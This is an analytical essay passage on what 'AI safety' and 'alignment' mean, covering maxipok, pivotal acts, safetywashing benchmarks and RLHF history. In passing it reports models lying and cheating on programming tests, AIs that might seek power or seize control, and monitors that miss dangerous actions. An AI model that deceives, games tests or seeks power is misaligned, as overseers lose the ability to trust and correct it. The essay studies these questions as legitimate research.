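A second argument is that value may have a low upper limit, in which case most surviving futures would come close to it. But badness probably has no similar limit, since there can always be more suffering, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

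The third argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than nearly all others that those others are worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups might divide the universe's resources and use them differently. The value of the future would then depend on how much each group got, and could fall anywhere between the extremes.

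Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against Maxipok* defended Bostrom. One objected that a heuristic can't be true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might adopt. The reader added that showing that better actions exist doesn't tell anyone how to find them, and suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most bad lock-ins would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise be, and so would count as existential catastrophes.

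Much of this disagreement is about how large a loss must be to count as existential. If a lock-in destroyed 95 percent of the value the future would otherwise have had, that reader would call it an existential catastrophe, and people working on existential safety would already be trying to prevent it. Under MacAskill and Trammell's stricter threshold, and with their illustrative figures, humanity would have survived, and the loss would count as a fall in F. Soares's argument has less force against "AI existential safety" than against plain "AI safety", because a permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if every AI involved behaved exactly as its designers intended. The world government that reduces the future's value by 5 percent is still a counterexample to maxipok, since hardly anyone would call a loss of that size existential.

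### Does anyone actually confuse the two?

The conflicts show that the confusion could be harmful, but not that people are confused. The best testimony for Soares comes from Critch. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he describes a strong drive among researchers to find an area that is definitely helpful, so that they don't have to worry about corporate ethics, geopolitics or how others will apply their work. Critch says that no field, including technical AI safety, fits that description.

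The comments on *Safety isn't safety without a social model* were sceptical. One person thought Critch was spelling out the consequences of his own beliefs about AI, not exposing a logical error that other people make. Another compared the supposed mistake to the "myth" that ball bearings are perfect spheres, arguing that everything is an approximation and what matters is whether it's good enough.

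Even if Critch is right about the researchers, his account doesn't show that the word "safety" is to blame. He makes the same criticism of technical alignment, the label Soares preferred. People who want to be sure they are helping could find reassurance in almost any name for their field.

The distribution of effort gives only indirect evidence. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. This would fit Soares's worry, but it has simpler explanations. Most people care more about not dying than about what happens to distant galaxies. Work on survival may also be easier. MacAskill and Trammell think work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels out its greater neglect, and MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his own view. A well-informed person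 could therefore work on survival without being confused about the ultimate goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found a mismatch between professed and applied concepts of safety, but that is a separate mistake about which harms count.

There is also some evidence against the third step. For a week in March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. The participants could hardly have debated which mattered more if they had confused the two. But people who take part in a philosophical debate are unusually likely to notice such distinctions, and an engineer new to a company's safety team might not.

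The debate did reveal a different confusion, about the word "extinction". One participant warned that it could mean the end of the human species or the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. If an AI killed everyone and built a civilisation of its own, only the first would have happened. On the second reading, AI safety is mostly about improving futures in which "we" survive, as a voter in *Discussion thread Existential Choices Debate Week* said. The same research can therefore count as preventing extinction under one definition and as improving the future under the other, which is a reason to be careful with the claim that safety workers ignore the quality of the future.

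Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, shows that a person can keep the label without making the mistake. Replying to Soares, he said that he sometimes calls the larger project "safe and beneficial AGI", or more casually "awesome post-AGI utopia". He uses "AGI safety" for one part of that project, making AGIs that don't kill everyone, and finds it useful to have separate terms. His introductory post *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* also relates the technical safety problem to the bigger picture of what AGI would need to realise its potential benefits. This is a good and easy solution to the confusion Soares describes, though it depends on people remembering to use the name for the larger project.

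### A goal that people can agree on

The commenter who found few conflicts also argued for the proxy, saying that safety makes sense on many moral views, whereas people disagree about what it means for things to "go great in the long run". They could work through those disagreements later, when existential risk is lower. A reader of *Against Maxipok* similarly argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. The reader worried that moving away from maxipok would lead towards pivotal acts, in which someone uses a powerful AI to change the world's situation decisively, probably without asking everyone else.

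This is a strong reply to Soares, who describes the goal as using AI to produce "long-term near-optimal outcomes". Even people who share his concern with the far future disagree about what those outcomes would be. An ordinary person's utopia might be a society like today's, with abundance and without its worst flaws. MacAskill suggests that this might be far less valuable than the best feasible future. Many people would be delighted with the ordinary utopia and alarmed by anyone who wanted to risk it for something better.

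MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia" rather than a particular ideal. Viatopia is a state from which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open and a thoughtful process for making major decisions. This goal is more specific than "things go great" but less partisan than a blueprint for an ideal society.

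Viatopia is also a proxy, as any target people can act on will be, because nobody can observe the value of the far future directly. It does better than safety on the examples above, because permanent surveillance and early lock-in would both count as failures. But it is harder to verify, since governments could argue endlessly about whether a process was thoughtful. Progress on safety can be hard to judge too. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, when they can't agree whether to slow AI down or to press on and solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system.

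The delay the commenter recommends makes sense only if the important choices stay open in the meantime. MacAskill and Assadi fear that AI could make the arrangements of the next few decades permanent. If so, people who postponed every question about values until the world was safe might be too late to change the answers.

### The precautionary principle

Soares also complains that people who use the word "safety" often endorse the precautionary principle "or other such nonsense", by which he means never taking on risks even when the benefits clearly dominate.

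This describes only the strongest versions of the precautionary principle. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without weighing its costs, so this version permits many risks. Soares is right about a rule against all risk, which would defeat itself because stopping AI has risks too, such as a plague that better medicine could have prevented.

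He gives no evidence that people who say "AI safety" believe in such a rule, and his own comparison with ordinary engineering suggests otherwise. He says people in that field recognise that safety isn't infinitely more important than everything else. Engineers still talk about safety all the time, so the word evidently doesn't commit them to avoiding every risk. The 2026 international report defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, which also allows for some danger.

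A very cautious policy does not require the precautionary principle either. With S at 0.8, a measure that raised it to 0.95 would be worth taking as long as it reduced F by less than about 16 percent. A delay can sacrifice even less. MacAskill and Trammell consider futures that last a billion years, and a ten-year pause would use up one hundred-millionth of that. If the pause did no other harm, a minute reduction in the risk of catastrophe would justify it. It might do other harm, such as delaying progress that would have saved lives or concentrating power in whoever enforces it, and people who give less weight to the far future will care more about these harms. In the two-factor model, though, the main danger of caution is that a temporary restriction becomes permanent.

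Soares himself accepts a good deal of caution. In the same 2022 post, he endorsed doing less AI capabilities research and publishing less of it, to give humanity time to work out alignment. He and Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about the book. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The respondents chose to attend, so the results are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

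Soares's positions are consistent, because he objects to refusing risks when the benefits clearly outweigh them, and he doesn't think they do here. But even if he drops the word "safety", opponents who hear him call for a halt will probably still accuse him of following the precautionary principle, an association he dislikes.

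## Does the label let an easier problem pass for the hard one?

Soares's second argument against the label "AI safety" is that a safe AI is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful. A pocket calculator will never kill a billion people, and neither will an AGI that its developers lock in a box and never consult. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), he worries that the label could lead researchers to build a "safe-but-useless AI" and then argue that it counts as an AGI. He wants them to build an AGI that can safely end the acute risk period, the time when someone could destroy humanity with a misaligned AGI.

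The difference matters because many groups are building AI. A company that makes a harmless system hasn't stopped its competitors from making a dangerous one. Soares therefore wants a system powerful enough to change that situation, and that power makes it hard to keep safe.

### A 50 percent chance of killing a billion people

Soares follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He uses this threshold to mark how much of the work a team has done. He wouldn't be happy with that level of risk, since an AGI right at the threshold would kill more than 500 million people in expectation. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting from certain extinction to anything better, so a team that reached even odds would have done most of the work. Soares expects it could then easily reduce the risk much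 further. He doesn't ask for certainty or mathematical proof, because he doubts anyone will be able to prove much about such systems.

Only people who share this pessimism would consider the threshold hard to meet. Someone else might think that a powerful AGI built with ordinary care would carry a 5 percent risk of such a disaster. That AGI would already count as safe, so they couldn't use the definition to judge how much work remained. The calculator also counts as safe, which is why Soares adds that the hard part is making a system both safe and relevant.

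To explain why the remaining risk should be easy to reduce, he compares AGI to a probabilistic circuit, a device that makes random choices while computing and is right only some of the time. If a circuit answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51 percent of the time, its owner can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. After n independent runs, right answers lead wrong ones by 0.02n on average, while that lead typically varies by only about √n. As n grows, the average lead eventually exceeds the variation, and the chance that the majority is right is roughly Φ(0.02√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

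| Independent runs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% |
| 5,001 | 92% |
| about 13,500 | 99% |

The method works because the owner can repeat the computation and the errors are independent. Nobody can repeat the deployment of an AGI that has killed everyone, and a majority of harmless AGIs can't undo the harm done by a lethal one. Repetition would make things much worse. If ten AGIs each had an independent 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them would cause one is about 0.1 percent.

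The errors probably wouldn't be independent anyway. David Johnston, commenting on So8res's post, asked whether two such AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with minor random differences, would have only a 25 percent chance of both killing more than a billion people. They would if each outcome depended on luck. But the 50 percent risk for each AGI might instead reflect ignorance about whether the design has a fatal flaw. In that case, two AGIs with the same design would nearly always succeed or fail together, so the chance of two disasters would be close to 50 percent.

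Soares says only that the two cases are a bit alike, and a weaker version of his point still holds. A team that knew how to get from near-certain disaster to even odds would probably know a good deal about what was still wrong. Engineers have often made unreliable machines much better by studying their failures, but an AGI team would have to study failures in weaker systems and hope that the lessons applied to stronger ones.

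Repetition can also help inside a single system. If three monitors each miss a tenth of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in a thousand will get past all three. If they tend to miss the same actions, nearly one in ten could. The comparison with circuits is a good reason to look for independent safeguards, but it doesn't show that the second half of the problem is easy.

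### Does one AI have to end the danger?

The pivotal acts that people at MIRI discuss are meant to end the acute risk period. The usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the chips developers need to train AI.

The commenter aogara told Soares that planning for a pivotal act was a bad idea. In aogara's view, safety is a continuing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness, alignment and deployment, and no single system can supply it.

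Bensinger replied that a successful pivotal act would need all those layers too. He agreed that safety has to last, since an act that only delayed disaster would have failed. He defended acting without everyone's consent by comparing it to a fire department putting out a fire first and asking for people's views afterwards. He then asked what alternative would stop ordinary people from training a world-destroying AGI on a home computer, which he expected to become possible eventually as computing gets cheaper.

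Aogara answered that governments and corporations would keep a large lead over individuals and could contain a rogue AGI by denying it resources and exposing its plans. Aogara saw nuclear non-proliferation and export controls on advanced chips as signs that governments can act competently, but considered gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, a strong counterexample. Aogara would be much more open to a dramatic act if a single laboratory were about to build something that could destroy the world.

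Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, feared that a pivotal act might cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. A team might wrongly convince itself that its AGI was safe enough to use, or a rival team might see its chips melting and switch on its own unfinished AGI.

Bensinger's comparison to firefighters is weakest here. People let firefighters act without a vote because they can see the fire and know that water puts it out. A team planning a pivotal act would be asking for the same trust while using a kind of machine nobody had used before. But his question about home computers is a good one, because aogara's answer works only as long as the defenders stay ahead.

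Whether a modest system that helps people monitor other AIs counts as an easy substitute depends on how safety can be achieved. If one AGI has to end the danger, such a system leaves the main problem unsolved. If safety comes from several layers of protection, it solves part of the problem. A useless AI isn't enough in either case, because aogara's plan also needs powerful, aligned AI on the defenders' side.

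### Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes usefulness part of the goal without requiring a pivotal act. His series of essays on solving the alignment problem, begun in 2025, opens with two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that act against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet. "Benefits" means having access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. In his view, the core problem is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety.

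| What happens | Carlsmith's term |
|---|---|
| Rogue AIs end up in control | Failing |
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents, and humanity keeps control | Avoiding the problem |
| People build them and keep control, but can't safely use their main capabilities | Handling the problem |
| People build them, keep control, can safely use their main capabilities, and have access to the benefits | Solving the problem |

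An AGI that sits in a box forever would at best count as handling the problem, so nobody could pass it off as a solution. Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits "costly non-failure", but he thinks people should accept it if necessary. They might also get the benefits another way, for example from fast AIs that are only somewhat smarter than humans.

Carlsmith's definition demands more than Soares's in one respect, because people must be able to use the main capabilities of a superintelligence safely, whereas Soares would settle for an AGI that could do one decisive job. It demands less in another, because someone could solve the problem as Carlsmith defines it while reckless competitors were still about to cause a catastrophe. He admits that solving it wouldn't be enough on its own in a very competitive world, but whoever solved it would have safe superintelligent help with the remaining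 dangers.

Carlsmith's definition also requires only access to the benefits of superintelligence, so it excludes a useless AI but allows a useful one to be misused. A totalitarian regime that could cure cancer with its superintelligence but used it mainly for bad purposes would still have solved the problem in his sense.

### Answering an easier question

Soares's argument assumes that people can swap one problem for another without noticing. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution in a 2002 paper. When people have to judge something difficult, they often judge something else that comes to mind more easily. In one study they discuss, researchers asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on recently. The answers had little to do with each other when the happiness question came first,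 but were closely related when the dating question did, presumably because the students were then judging their happiness by their love lives.

The hard question is whether a very powerful AI system would stay safe when nobody could check or stop it. An easier question is whether today's chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb. People can phrase both as "Is this AI safe?", so a shared label could plausibly make the two easier to confuse.

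Researchers might also choose the easier problem knowingly, because it is more convenient to study. Chatbots already exist, experiments on them are quick, and journals and conferences publish the results. If these incentives are why people work on chatbots, renaming the field would change little.

### Safety tests that measure ability

The best evidence that easier problems pass for safety comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each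 model's capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of AI on tasks that are hard for people to check | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
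| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get around refusals | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help make weapons | −0.88 |

A combination that captures 71 percent of the variation in a set of tests will correlate at about 0.84 with a typical test in the set. The correlations for TruthfulQA and ETHICS are very close to that, so they ranked these models almost as an ordinary test of ability would. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks were tied to capability in this way. A company could train a bigger model, point to its higher TruthfulQA score, and announce progress on safety without having done any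 safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Their example of calibration shows how one word can cover both an easier problem and a harder one. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the second term, had a correlation of only 0.20. A developer who compared models by their Brier scores could therefore mistake a more knowledgeable model for one that was better at judging its own uncertainty.

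A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. More capable models avoid more mistakes, including some that could be dangerous. Ren and colleagues object to claiming credit for improvements that would have happened anyway, and they want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow. They also note that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

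Soares fears that people will get safety by giving up capability, whereas the developer in the TruthfulQA example gets a better safety score by adding capability. The WMDP benchmark is closer to his case, because a model that knows less looks safer. Similarly, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because GPT-2 is too limited to help design a weapon.

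*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer example of useless safety. In the benchmark R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. About 53 percent of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

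Another benchmark, AgentHarm, deducts points for the share of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that fails through incompetence counts as safe. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest and was one of the least capable. But Mistral-Nemo, which did even worse on a hard science test, was among the least safe, so low capability alone doesn't guarantee a high score.

Later research makes it hard to treat "safety" as one measurable quantity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, a popular measure of bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some safety properties improve as models grow, some get worse, and many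 stay flat or give mixed results. A single safety score can therefore hide both the kind of substitution Soares fears and the kind Ren and colleagues found.

Ren and colleagues would not accept Soares's remedy, though. He comes from a tradition of abstract argument about alignment, which they blame for misleading machine learning researchers and want to replace with measurement. Measurement catches errors that arguments miss, as the Brier score shows. But nobody can yet run a benchmark on a superintelligence, so a field that studied only what it could measure would neglect the problem Soares considers hardest.

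### What researchers publish

Publication data seem at first to fit his complaint. Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract for *Whose Safety?*, a study mainly about the neglect of racial harm. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. Work on interpretability and understanding, which tries to explain what happens inside models, fell from 55.9 to 32.5 percent. Research on attacking models, constraining them and assessing their risks rose from 18 to 60 percent.

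The percentages are misleading because only 34 papers counted as safety research in 2020, compared with 1,282 in 2025. Silva warns that shares from years with so few papers are unstable. Agent foundations went from about six papers to about eight, while interpretability went from 19 to more than 400, so theory stayed small as the field added a great deal of other work. The study also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on catastrophic risk.

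The new work isn't clearly easier either. Attacking a language model to find its weaknesses may be more routine than developing a theory of agency, but researchers may also learn more from it about the systems people are building. It is more telling that control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together made up only 28 of 2,182 safety papers over six years, because those topics are much closer to the dangers people usually cite when they explain why the field matters.

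### Did the label cause this?

The label probably explains little of the shift. Researchers used "AI safety" throughout those six years, so the term alone can't explain why their subjects changed. Silva attributes the change to the spread of large language models, which gave researchers new systems to attack, train and protect. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares called the field alignment and still complained that almost nobody was working on the most central technical challenges.

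The label has a more believable role in safetywashing. Ren and colleagues describe three ways it happens: researchers treat work from well-known safety teams as safety research by default, companies try to look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability, and scientists describe capability work as safety work to please funders. All three depend on the label bringing respect or money, but Ren and colleagues don't measure how often each happens.

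Any other label that brought the same rewards would attract the same behaviour. MT-Bench, with its correlation of 0.79, is a test of alignment. ThomasW, another commenter on So8res's post, said that people had already presented InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, as alignment work, although it seemed to do nothing to reduce existential risk. He also doubted that many people made the mistake Soares described, thinking that "safety" meant building impotent systems, and in his experience it wasn't the biggest misunderstanding of the word. Some people took "safety" to mean keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he thought it was fairly easy to lead them from there to existential safety by describing an extreme safety hazard.

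ThomasW offers only one person's impression, but Soares gives no example of the mistake either. The benchmarks do show people measuring the wrong thing and calling it safety, but their error is mostly the opposite of the one Soares feared.

### Easier problems as stepping stones

Researchers may have a good reason to work on an easier problem. Christiano has defended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, as preparation for harder work. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted in November 2025, Wei Dai summarises the defence as the idea that researchers may have to align current models to learn how to align much more capable ones.

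This defence depends on whether success with current models carries over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, addressed the question in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also in November 2025. He considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", but thought researchers had met only the easy versions of the main problems. They could still read a record of what a model did and see whether something was wrong, he wrote, but would not be able to do that reliably with a system smarter than they were. The misaligned models they had found were also easy to catch, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning.

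Even Hubinger treats some success as evidence about the harder case. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from pre-training alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, at 5 to 10 percent. By late 2025 he had lowered it to 1 to 5 percent, because models had grown much larger without the problem appearing. His biggest worry was training AIs on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, which could reward them for gaining resources and power. He had put the chance of catastrophe from that at 20 to 25 percent, and he thought researchers had hardly encountered it yet.

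Hubinger wants to build stepping stones towards the hard problems. One method is to create "model organisms", AIs that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way to test whether their methods detect and correct the misalignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares them to the fruit flies that biologists study. Hubinger also hopes that AI will eventually do most alignment research, but he thinks people should work on the hard parts now because they will have to align the AI researcher itself, they need to know what to ask it to do, and a race between companies might leave too little time at the end.

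Others are more hopeful. In January 2026, the alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looked solvable. He recalled that nobody could be sure beforehand that alignment would survive the huge growth in reinforcement learning. Among the early models trained this way, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also become more aligned by several measures, but says they haven't improved enough to match the higher stakes.

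Soares doubts that such progress will last because he expects a "sharp left turn", when a system becomes generally capable but its alignment doesn't generalise as well as its abilities. If he is right, good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence about behaviour after it. In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, posted in March 2026, plex likewise asks readers to distinguish progress on making Claude friendly from progress on making superintelligence safe. The disagreement is about how AI systems will develop, and people could have it under any name, but calling both achievements "alignment" makes it easier to count one as the other.

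Dai makes a different objection to stepping stones, which would apply even if every researcher used clear terms. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if they probably won't notice it. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved problem. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so it could do more harm than good. Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

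He argues that the leaders who make the decisions are the ones who mistake the easier problem for the whole problem. If a minister hears that an AI has passed its safety tests, they may not ask what the tests left out.

The argument holds only if leaders delay deployment until the problems they can see are fixed. One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. One contract doesn't show how governments and companies usually behave, but if they often deploy systems with obvious faults, fixing those faults won't speed up deployment much and will make the deployed systems less harmful.

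## How and why did "alignment" change its meaning after 2018?

In 2018, "alignment" still mostly referred to problems with machines that nobody had built. Ordinary engineers then encountered a version of these problems in language models, and OpenAI found a remedy that also made a good product.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, only to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-3 didn't follow instructions, but it could do many useful things for people who knew how to set it up. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger describes typing in a list that pairs "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange", followed by "Apple" and an arrow. GPT-3 would probably add "Pomme", since such lists usually continue that way. It could therefore translate before anyone had trained it to translate on request, but developers still had to teach it to act as if it "wanted" to follow instructions.

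In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories, as though it were continuing a page of writing exercises. A version they had trained further wrote about the frog. More than 96 percent of the extra training data was in English, and the extra training used less than 2 percent as much computing power as the original, so it can hardly have taught the model French. They picked this prompt to illustrate the difference, so the example doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed.

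### What OpenAI called alignment

Ouyang and colleagues called the objective of predicting the next word on a web page "misaligned" because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They called the remedy "alignment".

The remedy was RLHF, in three steps. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt x a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that, as nearly as possible,

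P(contractors prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means a chance of about 88 percent. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the model that imitated the examples.

In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

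Ouyang and colleagues needed a definition of alignment to evaluate InstructGPT, and they found the existing ones vague and confusing. They wanted a model that acts in accordance with the user's intentions, which in practice meant one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They then replaced each of these qualities with something they could measure. For helpfulness, they relied mainly on contractors' preferences. They couldn't find out what a model believed, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest. They stopped asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, because this took too much guesswork about how people would use it. Instead they asked more specific questions, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These criteria were narrower than Yudkowsky's definition from seven years earlier, which was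 based on good outcomes in the real world.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" more broadly. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. InstructGPT also usually obeyed instructions that could do harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that work on current models doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but they hoped that RLHF would be a building block for solving those too.

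This may not have changed the meaning of the word. Christiano, who had defined "alignment" narrowly in 2018, co-wrote the paper. He has since said that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, while training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. By that standard, the frog story is clearly an example of alignment. The overall results are less clear, because if GPT-3 had already had the ability and only failed to use it, a good enough prompt should have made it about as useful as InstructGPT. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt. With the best one they found, GPT-3 still lost to InstructGPT 71 percent of the time, so the prompt closed less than half the gap. A better prompt might have closed more of it, but RLHF probably added some ability as well.

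Other researchers soon stopped making the distinction. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) treats alignment as a match between a model's outputs and its instructions. One of its examples asks for the sentiment of "I like this movie." A model that can't recognise sentiment and a model that ignores the request would both do badly by that standard. Krueger says AI researchers began to use "alignment" for "getting LLMs to do what we want", although it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do what we want. In the newer usage, Christiano's well-meaning assistant who buys the wrong fruit would count as misaligned.

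### "Superalignment" and "notkilleveryoneism"

OpenAI itself soon needed a separate name for the older problem. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), Leike said that OpenAI's alignment team of 2022 had two parts. "Practical alignment" dealt with OpenAI's most capable models, mainly GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" dealt with problems that didn't exist yet. After ChatGPT's success, the practical work moved to other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The scalable work became the "superalignment" team, with about 20 people. Leike said they chose the name to emphasise superintelligence, not to suggest that the other work didn't matter.

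OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) defines the problem as ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. It warns that RLHF won't be enough, because people can't reliably supervise such systems. OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years and 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, and distinguished the team's work from efforts to make ChatGPT safer or to reduce misuse and bias.

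The new name again referred to the older subject, machines much more capable than people, but OpenAI's wording was narrower than Yudkowsky's definition. A superintelligence that faithfully carried out a tyrant's intentions would satisfy it. The team planned to approach superintelligence indirectly, by first aligning an AI researcher of roughly human ability that would then help align its successors. OpenAI disbanded the team, the name's main user, in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left.

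Other people tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", a term unlikely to appeal to marketing departments. It was in use by March 2023, when a post on MIRI's website described a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem. It is unclear who coined it. Christiano found the proposal amusing and was sympathetic to using the term for work on the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone.

The term "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to dilute because it is so clumsy. A company can advertise a better-aligned chatbot, but announcing progress on notkilleveryoneism would make customers wonder whether the previous version was dangerous. The term's weakness is that it refers to one particular catastrophe. In one forum discussion, a participant advised people to avoid it unless they were confident that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. The term leaves out other existential catastrophes, such as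 an AI permanently seizing power but leaving some survivors.

### Coincidence, acceptance and money

The AI usage of "alignment" may have arisen independently of similar earlier uses. The sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt anticipated it in 1976, when they wrote about misalignment between what people do and what their culture expects of them. On Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman found no sign that Yudkowsky had taken the word from them, and presumes that he thought of it as part of normal intellectual vocabulary. The 2002 paper on value alignment may be another coincidence, since it had only 18 citations some two decades later, according to davidad in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*.

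Coincidence helps explain why "alignment" sounded natural to people who had never heard of MIRI, but it explains little of what happened in 2022. OpenAI already had an alignment team by then, and Ouyang and colleagues, who cited earlier work on alignment, applied the existing term to a new kind of system.

A community may also widen a term to win acceptance. The best-documented case is "AI safety". According to Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, people worried about extinction stretched the term to cover self-driving cars. "Alignment" has also widened. Language Log's *Alignment* reprints a call for papers for a special track on alignment at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Besides value alignment and superintelligence, the track covers defence against malicious users, interpretability, government regulation, and ways for affected communities to help choose the values. A broad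 list brings in more papers and allies, but the organisers may simply have thought the topics belong together.

The best evidence of a commercial incentive is Leike's own account. He told Filan that RLHF had made models "a lot more commercially valuable", and that this made it more attractive for companies to invest in research that produces such techniques. Ouyang and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2022 that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones.

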